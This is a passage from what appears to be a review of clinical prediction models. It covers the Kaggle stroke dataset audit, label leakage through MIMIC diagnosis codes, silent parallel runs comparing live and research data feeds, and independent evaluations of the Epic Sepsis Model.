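All of this is the authors' own testimony, and its strength varies. The Indonesian statement describes a plan. The single successful diagnosis might have happened in a demonstration, and it doesn't show how many strokes the model missed. Only the heart clinic account describes a deployment under way. None of the hospitals or clinics has confirmed these accounts, and some authors in this group of papers were unreliable about where their data came from. The evidence that doctors treated patients with these models is therefore much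 weaker than for QRISK2 or QCovid, where public bodies confirmed the use and counted the patients.

The Medical Republic reports that developers had built 11 further models into computer or phone tools, and that two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public. A medical device patent held by the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California also cites one model. A patent can cite a paper as background, so the citation does not show that the device uses the model or that anyone has made the device.

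Gibson and colleagues also found the papers cited in 86 review articles, though in no policy documents. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, told Retraction Watch that this had "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a review of stroke models, included ten studies that used Kaggle data, three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries. The Kaggle datasets are not identified in the review, so some may be sounder than the two in the audit.

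Gibson's team reasonably warns that poor predictions can lead to patients missing treatment they need or getting treatment they do not. However, the audit did not measure how wrong the predictions are. Anyone who made up a stroke table would probably make strokes more common in older people, so a model built on it could rank real patients tolerably well by age alone, yet give risk percentages that are far off. Measuring the error would require testing the model on real patients with known outcomes.

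### Retractions and the authors' defences

Springer Nature and MDPI had each published 11 of the papers, and Elsevier nine. By the time Retraction Watch reported on the audit in May 2026, the Springer Nature journal *Scientific Reports* had retracted three because the authors could not establish the data's origin or accuracy. Smut Clyde quotes a June retraction notice that gives the unconfirmed provenance of both tables as the reason. On 10 July QUT put the total number of retractions at seven, less than 6% of the 125 studies, although the publishers were still investigating others.

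Most of the defences relied on how many other people had used the data. When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of one of the papers, replied with a list of 25 other articles based on the same table. He argued that its presence in the literature showed that researchers accepted it. The journal retracted his paper in April. In July, researchers who had used the stroke table in a new preprint defended their choice by saying that more than 100 papers had used it. They took that figure from the audit that had condemned the table, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

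Popularity is a poor defence because each new user adds to it without checking anything. It would be a better argument if some of the earlier users had traced the data to a hospital. Several did name a source for the stroke data, but the sources conflict:

- clinics in Bangladesh, in two papers
- "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as AIMS and the World Health Organization
- clinical volunteers
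- health records from the consultancy McKinsey & Company

Barnett believes most of these authors were lying. Some may have copied the claim from someone else, but at most one of the four accounts is likely to be true. Another paper made clinical recommendations even though its authors admitted they did not know where the data came from.

Kaggle said in its defence that the tables break none of its rules. Its spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to describe what they upload, that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate", and that the datasets are for developing and comparing methods rather than for medical decisions. Such data are suited to that use. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* used a different table of 1,000 records in this way. Its authors wrote that they could not confirm whether the records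 came from real patients and would treat them only as a benchmark. But a benchmark is useful only if users know what it is, and neither of the tables that Gibson audited came with enough information for that. Kaggle also gives rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets, which encourages them to attract users but not to document the data.

Gibson and colleagues want journals and data repositories to require provenance statements. The conflicting accounts of the stroke table suggest that a statement alone would not be enough, since authors who volunteered a false source could also enter one on a form. Somebody would also have to contact the named hospital. Dominy describes a stricter proposal from Felix Ritchie, a specialist in data access, for a register of validated datasets and a rule that journals publish only work that uses them. This would stop a fabricated table, but it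 would cost far more and could exclude genuine data from hospitals that cannot afford certification.

The two tables cannot show how common the problem is, because Barnett's group chose them for being widely used and poorly documented. The group plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether these two are unusual.

### The stroke photographs that Kaggle removed

A separate stroke dataset on Kaggle contained photographs of faces, which its creator described as 1,024 images of "different patients" with facial droop. Barnett and Gibson found that it included several photographs each of George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Sylvester Stallone. It also included children and many people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis not caused by stroke. Some images appeared more than once, so a random split could have put the same person in both the training and the test data.

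A paper in *Scientific Reports* in December 2025 used these photographs to train a model to detect strokes in real time. The journal retracted it on 29 June 2026 and took down the text to protect the people in the pictures.

Barnett had told Kaggle that the dataset was scientifically worthless, but Kaggle did not remove it. He then matched four of the photographs to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* and alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle about copyright. By July Kaggle had removed the photographs. The page now shows an error message with no explanation, so a researcher who follows a link to it from a published paper cannot learn what was wrong with the data. At least two papers published in 2026 used the photographs.

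The stroke table, which has columns for glucose and smoking, was still online then, and researchers were building models on it. Kaggle removed the photographs because someone owned them, but nobody has claimed ownership of the table.

### Codes that do not exist yet

Even a well-documented dataset can mislead. MIMIC-IV is a public database of patients admitted to the emergency department or intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its curators explain that trained staff assign the diagnosis codes after discharge, based on the signed notes. A model that uses those codes to predict events during the same stay therefore relies on information that was not yet available. This is label leakage, in which an input contains the outcome or clinicians' knowledge of it.

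In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, published in December 2025, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues tested how well ICD codes alone could predict death in hospital, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. They used data on 180,640 patients with 422,534 admissions between 2008 and 2019. They built one model with logistic regression and two with methods that combine many decision trees (random forest and XGBoost). They split the admissions by date, with 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. They also kept anyone with an admission in the training data out of the other two sets, so that repeat patients could not inflate the models' measured performance.

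The AUROCs were 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.971 for random forest and 0.973 for XGBoost. These are higher than the figures for published models that used the same data and many more inputs. (The paper gives the number of deaths as 8,573 in one place and 8,417 in another, a difference too small to affect the result.)

The codes with the most weight in the logistic regression explain why. An odds ratio is the factor by which the presence of a code multiplies the odds of death:

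| Code | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
| Palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |

An odds ratio of 98 would raise a 2% risk of death to about 67%. The code for brain death records the outcome the model is meant to predict. Codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders usually mean that doctors already expected the patient to die, and the do-not-resuscitate code was the most important input to XGBoost. The wide intervals for brain death and coma make their exact rank unreliable. Some other codes near the top, such as acute sinusitis with an odds ratio of 37, probably reflect rare diagnoses that happened to be more common among the patients who died.

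Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, the patient develops septic shock, and days later the patient's heart stops. The finished record contains codes for all of these under one admission. On the first day, when a warning might have helped, only the code for abdominal pain would have been available.

Using only the diagnosis codes that American hospitals mark as present on admission would not prevent leakage, because staff add the marks after assigning the codes, and a live tool would have neither. Leakage can also come through clinicians' actions, such as an antibiotic order from a doctor who already suspects sepsis, but unlike the codes, the order exists when the tool runs.

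### What happens when the codes are missing

A simplified model shows what this would do to a live tool. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 patients die, and that the only input is the palliative care code. Staff eventually record it for 120 of the patients who die and 98 of those who survive. The model learns that the risk is 55% with the code and 0.8% without it. In live use no patient has the code yet, and the tool reads a missing code as "no":

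| | Validation on finished records | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the code | 218 | 0 |
| Patients flagged at a 10% threshold | 218 | 0 |
| Deaths predicted | 200 | 82 |
| Deaths observed | 200 | 200 |
| O/E ratio | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The tool gives everyone the same low score and never raises an alert. It understates risk because it learned that patients without the code are fairly safe, which is true only at the end of a stay. A real model would have other inputs, such as blood pressure, and would not fall all the way to 0.50. It might also receive codes from earlier admissions, which can be useful for long-term conditions such as diabetes.

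### How common the practice is

To find out how common this mistake was, Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar for prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV and took the 50 studies with the most citations per year for each database. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted an event during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs. The curators of both databases had warned against this in their documentation, so better provenance statements would not have prevented it unless developers read them.

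The 40.2% figure applies to much-cited studies of one hospital's data. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the practice is at least as common with private hospital data, where outsiders cannot see how the codes arose, but say they have no evidence for this. Hospitals also code differently, and one that keeps a dated list of each patient's current problems could supply diagnoses to a live tool without leakage.

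The figure also counts any use of same-admission codes, however little it affected the results. Codes for diabetes and high blood pressure alone would inflate a model's performance little, since doctors usually know about these conditions when the patient arrives, but a code for cardiac arrest could inflate it a great deal. Ramadan and colleagues did not rebuild the 37 models without the codes, so the AUROC of 0.976 shows how much information the codes can leak but not how much they inflated any particular paper's results. The review also did not establish whether any hospital had deployed one of the models.

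They advise developers to fix the moment of prediction in advance and to use the time the EHR stored each value rather than the time attached to the event, because the two can differ, as they did for the Stockholm vital signs. MIMIC has no storage times for its diagnosis codes, so it can't be used to determine which diagnoses a live tool would have had. To measure the loss, a hospital would have to run the model on its records as they stand during the stay.

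## Parallel runs: the same model on research data and on live data

From July 2020 to June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital ran a model on patients' records as they stood during each stay, without showing the scores to clinicians. Afterwards they ran the same model on the research copy of those records. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compares the two sets of scores to measure how much accuracy the model lost on the live data feed.

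The model is a logistic regression that predicts each day whether an adult inpatient will develop an infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that attacks the bowel, often after antibiotics. The team fitted it to 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, 1,589 (0.9%) of which included an infection. Its 8,070 yes-or-no inputs cover demographics, earlier diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results, vital signs and the wards where the patient has stayed.

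### Two routes out of one record

Software copies most of the EHR into a reporting database every night, and a second process reshapes the data and loads them into the hospital's research database. An entry usually takes between a day and a week to arrive. That is fast enough for research but too slow for a daily score, because half the patients in the study left the hospital within five days.

The team therefore built a second route that fetched drugs, vital signs and ward locations from the EHR with a delay of less than eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift. Laboratory results and admissions came through the same connections as before. The live route still relied partly on the research database for a patient's history before the current stay. Both routes used the same code to turn the data into the 8,070 inputs.

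The two routes also identified inpatients differently. Research queries used a visit-type code, which staff can change during or after a stay, while the live system used the hospital's census of who was in a bed.

### Splitting the loss into time and infrastructure

Call the AUROC on research data from 2019–20 A, the AUROC on research data from 2020–21 B, and the AUROC on live data from 2020–21 C. A hospital that validates a model on old records and then switches it on sees only A and C. The loss, A − C, mixes two causes, since both the year and the data route have changed. With B, the loss splits in two:

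A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The first bracket compares data from two different years that came through the same route, so it measures temporal shift. The second compares two routes for the same patients in the same year, so it measures infrastructure shift. To get B, the team waited until the live period was over and extracted that period's data again from the research database.

| Data | Stays | AUROC | Brier score |
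|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, research database (A) | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, research database (B) | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed (C) | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The total loss in AUROC was 0.011. The time part was 0.778 − 0.783 = −0.005, so the second year's patients were slightly easier to rank. The infrastructure part was 0.783 − 0.767 = +0.016. Without B, the pandemic would have been the obvious explanation for the loss, because it changed the hospital's wards and patients in the second year.

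These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The live year had only 188 infections, and the 95% interval for the total loss runs from −0.033 to 0.056. The infrastructure part was not statistically significant either. The paper's statement that the gap was "primarily due to infrastructure shift" therefore describes this hospital's year and does not establish a general rule. The team resampled each dataset separately, although B and C contain the same patients. Resampling the same patients in both would have cancelled some of the chance variation and probably narrowed the interval.

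Calibration, by contrast, worsened more with time than with the change of route. The team measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. The score rose by about 0.023 with time and by 0.003 with the change of route.

The scores are a long way from real probabilities, although Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair. Only 0.6% of the 2019–20 patients were infected, and a tool that gave every patient a risk of 0.6% would have a Brier score of about 0.006. A Brier score of 0.163 implies that a typical uninfected patient's highest score was around 0.4. The change in Brier score between years mainly reflects higher scores for uninfected patients, who made up nearly all of the total. At the same alert threshold, the share of flagged patients who became infected fell from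 3.6% to 2.6%.

### Tracing the difference to particular inputs

To find the source of the infrastructure gap, the researchers first compared each patient's highest score from the live feed with the highest score from the research data. The correlation was 0.9, but in 46 stays (0.2%) the two scores differed by at least 0.5.

Of those 46 stays, 41 included days on which the live system failed to run, more than seven in nearly every case. It failed on 10 of the study's 356 days, all during the winter, when a fault delayed the feed of admissions and transfers. A patient's highest score may have been due on a day when the tool produced none. There are too few of these patients for their missing scores to have much effect on the AUROC of the whole group.

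The team then compared the model's 8,070 inputs. Between the research data and the live data, 6,178 inputs (77%) differed on at least one patient-day, and 1,612 (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days. Many inputs have almost no weight in the model, so differences in them have little effect on its predictions.

In the last step, the researchers replaced one group of inputs in the live data with the research database's values for the same patient-days and recalculated the AUROC. If it rose, the live version of that group had been lowering accuracy. They ran this only on data from 10 July to 21 December, because it needed so much computation. The live AUROC for those months was 0.769.

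| Inputs taken from the research database | AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in earlier stays | 0.787 | +0.018 |
| Drugs in the current stay | 0.774 | +0.005 |
| Ward locations | 0.772 | +0.003 |
| Body mass index | 0.770 | +0.001 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 | −0.001 |
| Earlier diagnoses | 0.767 | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | 0.766 | −0.003 |

Ötles and colleagues single out the two drug groups and the locations. The evidence is much stronger for drugs in earlier stays than for locations. Swapping the locations gained 0.003, which is no larger than the loss from swapping the vital signs. The paper gives no intervals for the swaps, so changes of that size may be due to chance. The swaps also cover a period that was almost over when the feed began to fail, so the results reflect the live route on ordinary days.

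Even records of past drugs caused trouble, because a stay that had ended the week before might not have reached the research database yet. The live route therefore had to combine research tables with its own. It also had to classify past visits as inpatient stays or not, based on a code that staff can change later.

### Faults that can be fixed and facts that do not exist yet

The researchers traced the differences to two causes. The first was a mistake in the new route. The EHR passed the same ward locations to both routes, but each route translated them differently. This is a smaller fault of the same kind as the QRISK2 mapping fault, and a hospital can correct it by using the same translation code in both routes.

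The second cause is that staff keep editing the record. They change the start and end dates of a drug as treatment changes. The name of a laboratory test can change when a first result leads to further testing, and the flag that marks a result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. A research extract contains the final version of these entries. Better software cannot supply a value that nobody has entered yet, so the team replaced drug orders, which doctors often cancel or amend, with records of drugs actually given, which arrive later but are more stable.

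B may therefore overstate the model's performance. If some of the 0.783 depended on corrections that staff made after the prediction, improving the live feed could not recover that part. Those corrections leak later information into the test, as the discharge codes in MIMIC do, though far less of it.

Michigan then used the model in care. *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* (Tang, Shepard and colleagues, 2025) compared the year before the model was introduced with 2023, when high scores prompted extra handwashing and antibiotic reviews. Infections hardly changed, going from 5.76 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days, but use of piperacillin-tazobactam, a common antibiotic combination, fell by about a sixth. Fixing a data feed protects a model's accuracy, but patients benefit only if the alerts lead to effective action.

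### The same approach in Boston

Kamineni, Ötleş and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of data-driven models to predict daily risk of Clostridioides difficile*, repeated the test at Massachusetts General Hospital with a model fitted to that hospital's own data. The AUROC was 0.744 on research data from 2019 and 0.748 on daily extracts from the same months of 2021. The later period had 119 infections, so a difference this small is not detectable.

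The Boston model had only 799 inputs, a tenth of Michigan's number, because the developers cut the list to save computing time. Fewer inputs give the two routes fewer places to disagree, which might explain the better result. But the team did not extract the 2021 period again from the research database, so an easier year could have hidden a loss in performance caused by the live feed, as it partly did at Michigan.

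### Twelve models at Stanford

*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) reports that all twelve machine-learning models tested at Stanford's hospital performed worse on live data than on research data. The models were trained on research data from 2015 to 2021. Each predicts, when a doctor orders a blood test, whether one of its results will be abnormal, with the aim of reducing unnecessary tests. For five weeks in January and February 2023, the models ran whenever a doctor signed such an order, without showing doctors their predictions. The AUROC was lower on live data by 0.01 for calcium, 0.08 for sodium and about 0.05 on average.

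The researchers offer several explanations. Patients and care may have changed since 2021, the mapping between the research database and the live one may have been imperfect, and some data that looked available at the time of the order may not have been. They could not tell which explanations were right without a research extract of the same five weeks. The patients had changed for magnesium tests, where the average age was 53 in the research sample and 62 in the live one. The group of tests that includes sodium had the largest drop, but age does not explain it because the average ages were almost equal (54.6 and 55.4).

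### Forms that are filled in late

A London study shows how the timing of data entry can change which tool looks best. In *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) built two models to predict whether a patient will need intensive care after a planned operation. One used only routine data such as age, laboratory results and the type of surgery. The other added the forms that staff complete when they book the operation and assess the patient beforehand. The team added up the patients' individual probabilities to predict how many beds each of three hospital sites would need.

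In the records of past operations, the booking and assessment fields were 85–95% complete. When the team ran the models silently for three weeks in April and May 2024, the same fields were only 45–55% complete, because staff had yet to fill many of them in. Routine data were about as complete as before. At the largest site, the typical error (root mean square error) in the number of beds predicted one day ahead was:

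| Method | Past records | Live data |
|---|---|---|
| Model with routine data only | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Model with the forms added | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Bed requests already in the record | 0.96 | 1.64 |

On past records, the hospital's existing bed requests looked best and the simpler model worst, but on live data the order reversed. A retrospective study would have led the hospital to choose the wrong model or to decide that it didn't need one.

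The live test lasted only three weeks, with 710 operations and 81 admissions to intensive care, and the team could not calculate intervals for these errors. At another site, the existing requests beat both models even on live data. Patients in the live weeks were also less likely to need intensive care (11.4%, compared with 16.5% in the retrospective test). Hunter and colleagues think the late forms matter more than changes over time, because both models had performed steadily over eight months of past records. This is reasonable, but they did not check it by extracting the data for the same three weeks again once the forms were complete.

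### An image format that made a model useless

The largest drop occurred at a hospital in Toronto, where researchers found most of the cause. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones will need surgery for a blockage. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the development data, but 0.50, no better than guessing, on 523 kidneys in a silent trial from August to December 2020. In the silent trial, it flagged every kidney as blocked.

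The team suspected three differences: the new patients were younger, more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different despite the same preparation. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

The problem was the image format. The development images were JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, while the trial images were PNG files, which keep it. A doctor would see the same kidney in either format, but when the researchers saved the trial images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.84, or 0.85 with age and side included.

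As in Michigan's input swap, the patients stayed the same and the team changed one thing about their data. Although the AUROC recovered, the repaired version correctly cleared only about 30% of the unblocked kidneys at the threshold the team had set, compared with 69% in the original test. After the team retrained the model with the trial data added, it reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on a second silent group of 711 kidneys and cleared just over half of the unblocked ones.

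### Tests with small gaps

Some live tests have found almost no loss in performance. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, trained separate models of delirium, sepsis and kidney injury for each of three German hospitals. The average AUROC at discharge was 94.8% on past records and 94.2% live. However, the delirium model at one hospital scored over four points lower live on the day of admission, while the sepsis models did better live.

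The models probably did well partly because the developers had trained them on deliberately incomplete copies of records as well as complete ones, which made them better able to handle gaps in the live data. A score at discharge comes too late to serve as a warning. Clinicians could see these predictions, so treatment may have changed some of the outcomes.

The German software logged the exact inputs behind every prediction, so the team could run one hospital's logged inputs through the models trained at the others. With the data held fixed, the average AUROC fell from 94.2% to 86.3%. In that study, moving a model to another hospital reduced performance far more than moving it from research data to the live feed.

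*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict In-Hospital Mortality* describes a model that predicts death in hospital. Its AUROC was 0.87 on past records and 0.86 on live ones. The AUROC of the Covid-19 model in *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* fell further, from 0.951 to 0.868. The paper calls the two results similar, partly because the area under the precision-recall curve rose slightly. The interval for the live AUROC is narrow, 0.868 to 0.869, but the test produced about 110,000 predictions on only 445 patients, and repeated predictions for one patient are not independent.

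*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a silent run of a newer system that reads free text, on 884 clinical notes between May and July 2025. The system detects side effects of cancer treatment and does not predict risk. It performed worse than in retrospective tests, which the paper attributes to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. That may be right, but performance would also have dropped if the live notes had been incomplete or had arrived in another form.

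| Study | Tool | AUROC on past records | AUROC on live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ötles and colleagues | *C. difficile* infection, Michigan | 0.778 | 0.767 |
| Kamineni and colleagues | *C. difficile* infection, Boston | 0.744 | 0.748 |
| Corbin and colleagues | Twelve blood test results | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| Hunter and colleagues | Intensive care after surgery, with forms | 0.92 | 0.88 |
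| Kwong and colleagues | Blocked kidneys | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sun and colleagues | Three conditions, at discharge | 0.948 | 0.942 |

Only the Michigan study separated the change due to time from that due to the data route. The other rows show what happened to each tool, but not how much of it was due to data.

### What a parallel run isolates

A parallel run uses the same model, patients and period for both data sources, so any difference between the two results must come from how the data were extracted, transformed or timed. If the run is also silent, meaning that clinicians don't see its alerts, the alerts cannot have changed the outcomes.

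The comparison cannot detect errors that both routes share. If a nurse types a false temperature or a clerk files a result under the wrong patient, the error enters the EHR and passes through both routes. Alexander Reid's weight of 145 kg would have appeared in both the live feed and the research database. Agreement between the two therefore shows that the live tool receives the data its developers would have used, but not that the data are correct.

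Such comparisons are rare partly because they take a lot of work and time. A hospital has to build a live feed before it knows whether the model is worth using. It must then store every input the tool receives, wait for the research copy to stop changing (at Michigan most changes came within 30 days of discharge) and match the two for each patient. Matching is harder where the research data are anonymised, as at Stanford. Comparisons also take longer when the outcome is rare. At Michigan's infection rate, halving the width of the interval around the live AUROC would take about four years of admissions.

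*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found only 75 qualifying studies from 2015 to 2025. Their methods varied widely, and there were no formal guidelines. Most reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the tool's outputs against what was true of the patients at the time. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project, CANAIRI, is writing guidance, and that its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory. If a rule required only a silent trial, hospitals would still have only A and C, and they would need to extract the data for that period again to learn whether a drop came from the patients or the feed.

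As a less resource-intensive long-term solution, Ötles and colleagues suggest a database that keeps every past state of the record, as Netflix does with the data behind its recommendations. Developers could then train and test a model on exactly what the record contained at eight o'clock on a given morning, before anyone corrected it.

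## Independent evaluations of a tool in use: the Epic Sepsis Model

The AUROC of the *C. difficile* model at the University of Michigan's hospital fell by about 0.01 between old research data and the live feed. For the Epic Sepsis Model, which the same hospital was running at the time, the developer had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers at the hospital measured 0.63. Faulty data could explain part of this larger gap, but so could a different definition of sepsis, a different mix of patients or a poorly designed model.

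### How the tool works and who uses it

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the records software made by Epic Systems, an American company. That software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

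Version 1 is a penalised logistic regression. It works like the formula in the diabetes example, except that the fitting shrinks the weights so that chance patterns in the development data count for less. Its inputs include demographic details, laboratory results and drugs such as antibiotics. The software gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic suggests an alert threshold between 5 and 8, but each hospital chooses its own.

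Epic released version 2 in 2022. By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

### The 2021 validation at Michigan

The Michigan researchers studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%). With the hospital's alert threshold of 6, the results were these:

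| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The tool flagged 18% of all stays, with a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Even if staff had responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

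Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the tool flagged. If those 183 are the tool's contribution, staff would have had to look at 38 flagged patients to find each one.

### Two definitions of sepsis

In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Singh explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practice varies between hospitals, and a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed may have neither a billing code for sepsis nor an antibiotic order. Singh objects that a model built this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and clinicians miss some cases.

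The evaluators counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also counted a stay with a sepsis diagnosis code, but only if measurements showed two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours.

A favourable 2023 evaluation by Cull and colleagues, cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), fits Singh's explanation. It used ICD-10 codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The evaluation took place at another hospital, though, so the patients differed as well as the definition. Singh criticised Epic for using a definition with little clinical meaning, but did not accuse it of a mistake in its analysis.

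Epic disagreed, according to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*. Its spokesperson said the tool would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The spokesperson also said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before launch and had picked a threshold that produced more false alarms, and that customers could see the full formula.

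The complaint about the threshold is weak, because a hospital committee had chosen 6, which is within Epic's suggested range, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The objection about tuning is stronger in principle, but Dutta and colleagues describe version 1 as a model with fixed weights. A hospital could change when it sent alerts and to whom, but not how the model ranked patients. Flagging the 183 patients is a benefit if doctors would have acted on the alerts. Whether that benefit justifies flagging 6,971 hospital stays depends on how much time staff have.

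### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the score

Two patients might have the same vital signs and the same predicted risk of 2%. One patient's doctor suspects an infection and orders an antibiotic. If an antibiotic order has a weight of 1.5, as diabetes had in the earlier example, that patient's predicted risk rises to 8.4% at the next calculation and crosses a 6% threshold. The software alerts the doctor who ordered the antibiotic. If the patient meets the criteria for sepsis an hour later, a validation study counts the alert as a correct early warning.

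This is label leakage through clinicians' actions. The order is already in the record when the tool runs, so the tool performs about as well live as it did on old records but adds little to what the doctor already knows.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came this way. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital between October 2018 and December 2020, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood in severe illness, as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

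The team took each patient's highest score and changed only the point at which they stopped counting:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row closely matches the 2021 result. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert at that stage gave no information about a patient's risk.

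The paper also gives an AUROC of 0.53 using only scores from before the blood culture order. By then a patient might already have had a lactate test or antibiotics, so the data still reflected some of the clinician's suspicion. The 0.47 excludes scores after any of the four orders, so it is the better estimate of how well the tool predicts sepsis before a doctor suspects it. The AUROC was 0.61 before an order for fluids, 0.55 before an order for either fluids or antibiotics, and 0.49 before an order for either a lactate test or a blood culture.

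The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is not due to leakage alone, because stopping earlier also gives the model less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and drug orders on record when they met the criteria, but 22 at the time of the first suspicious order. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. About 0.09 of the Epic model's loss therefore seems to come from predicting earlier, and the remaining 0.06 is consistent with a reliance on orders. This division is rough because the two models differ in other ways too.

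The method may also exaggerate the fall. It uses each patient's highest score, but a patient who gets an order indicating suspected sepsis soon after arrival has only a few scores, while a patient who never gets one has scores for the whole stay. This could explain why the AUROC was slightly below 0.5. The data include part of the pandemic, when sepsis alerts rose, but Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19.

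### Nine hospitals and two emergency departments

The largest study of version 1 covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the results for each hospital from the researchers:

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
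|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick patients, and that such tools may be most useful in hospitals with less severe cases.

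The table supports this only in part. Hospitals A and B had the most sepsis and by far the worst results. Among the other seven there is hardly any trend. Hospital E, for example, had more sepsis than hospital H and a much better AUROC. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate three factors that tend to occur together, and differences in how staff record data could explain some of the variation.

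Patel and colleagues combined these results with the two Michigan studies and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. The eleven pooled results are not fully independent. Nine come from one network, and the two Michigan studies overlap in time, so many of the same stays count twice. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models.

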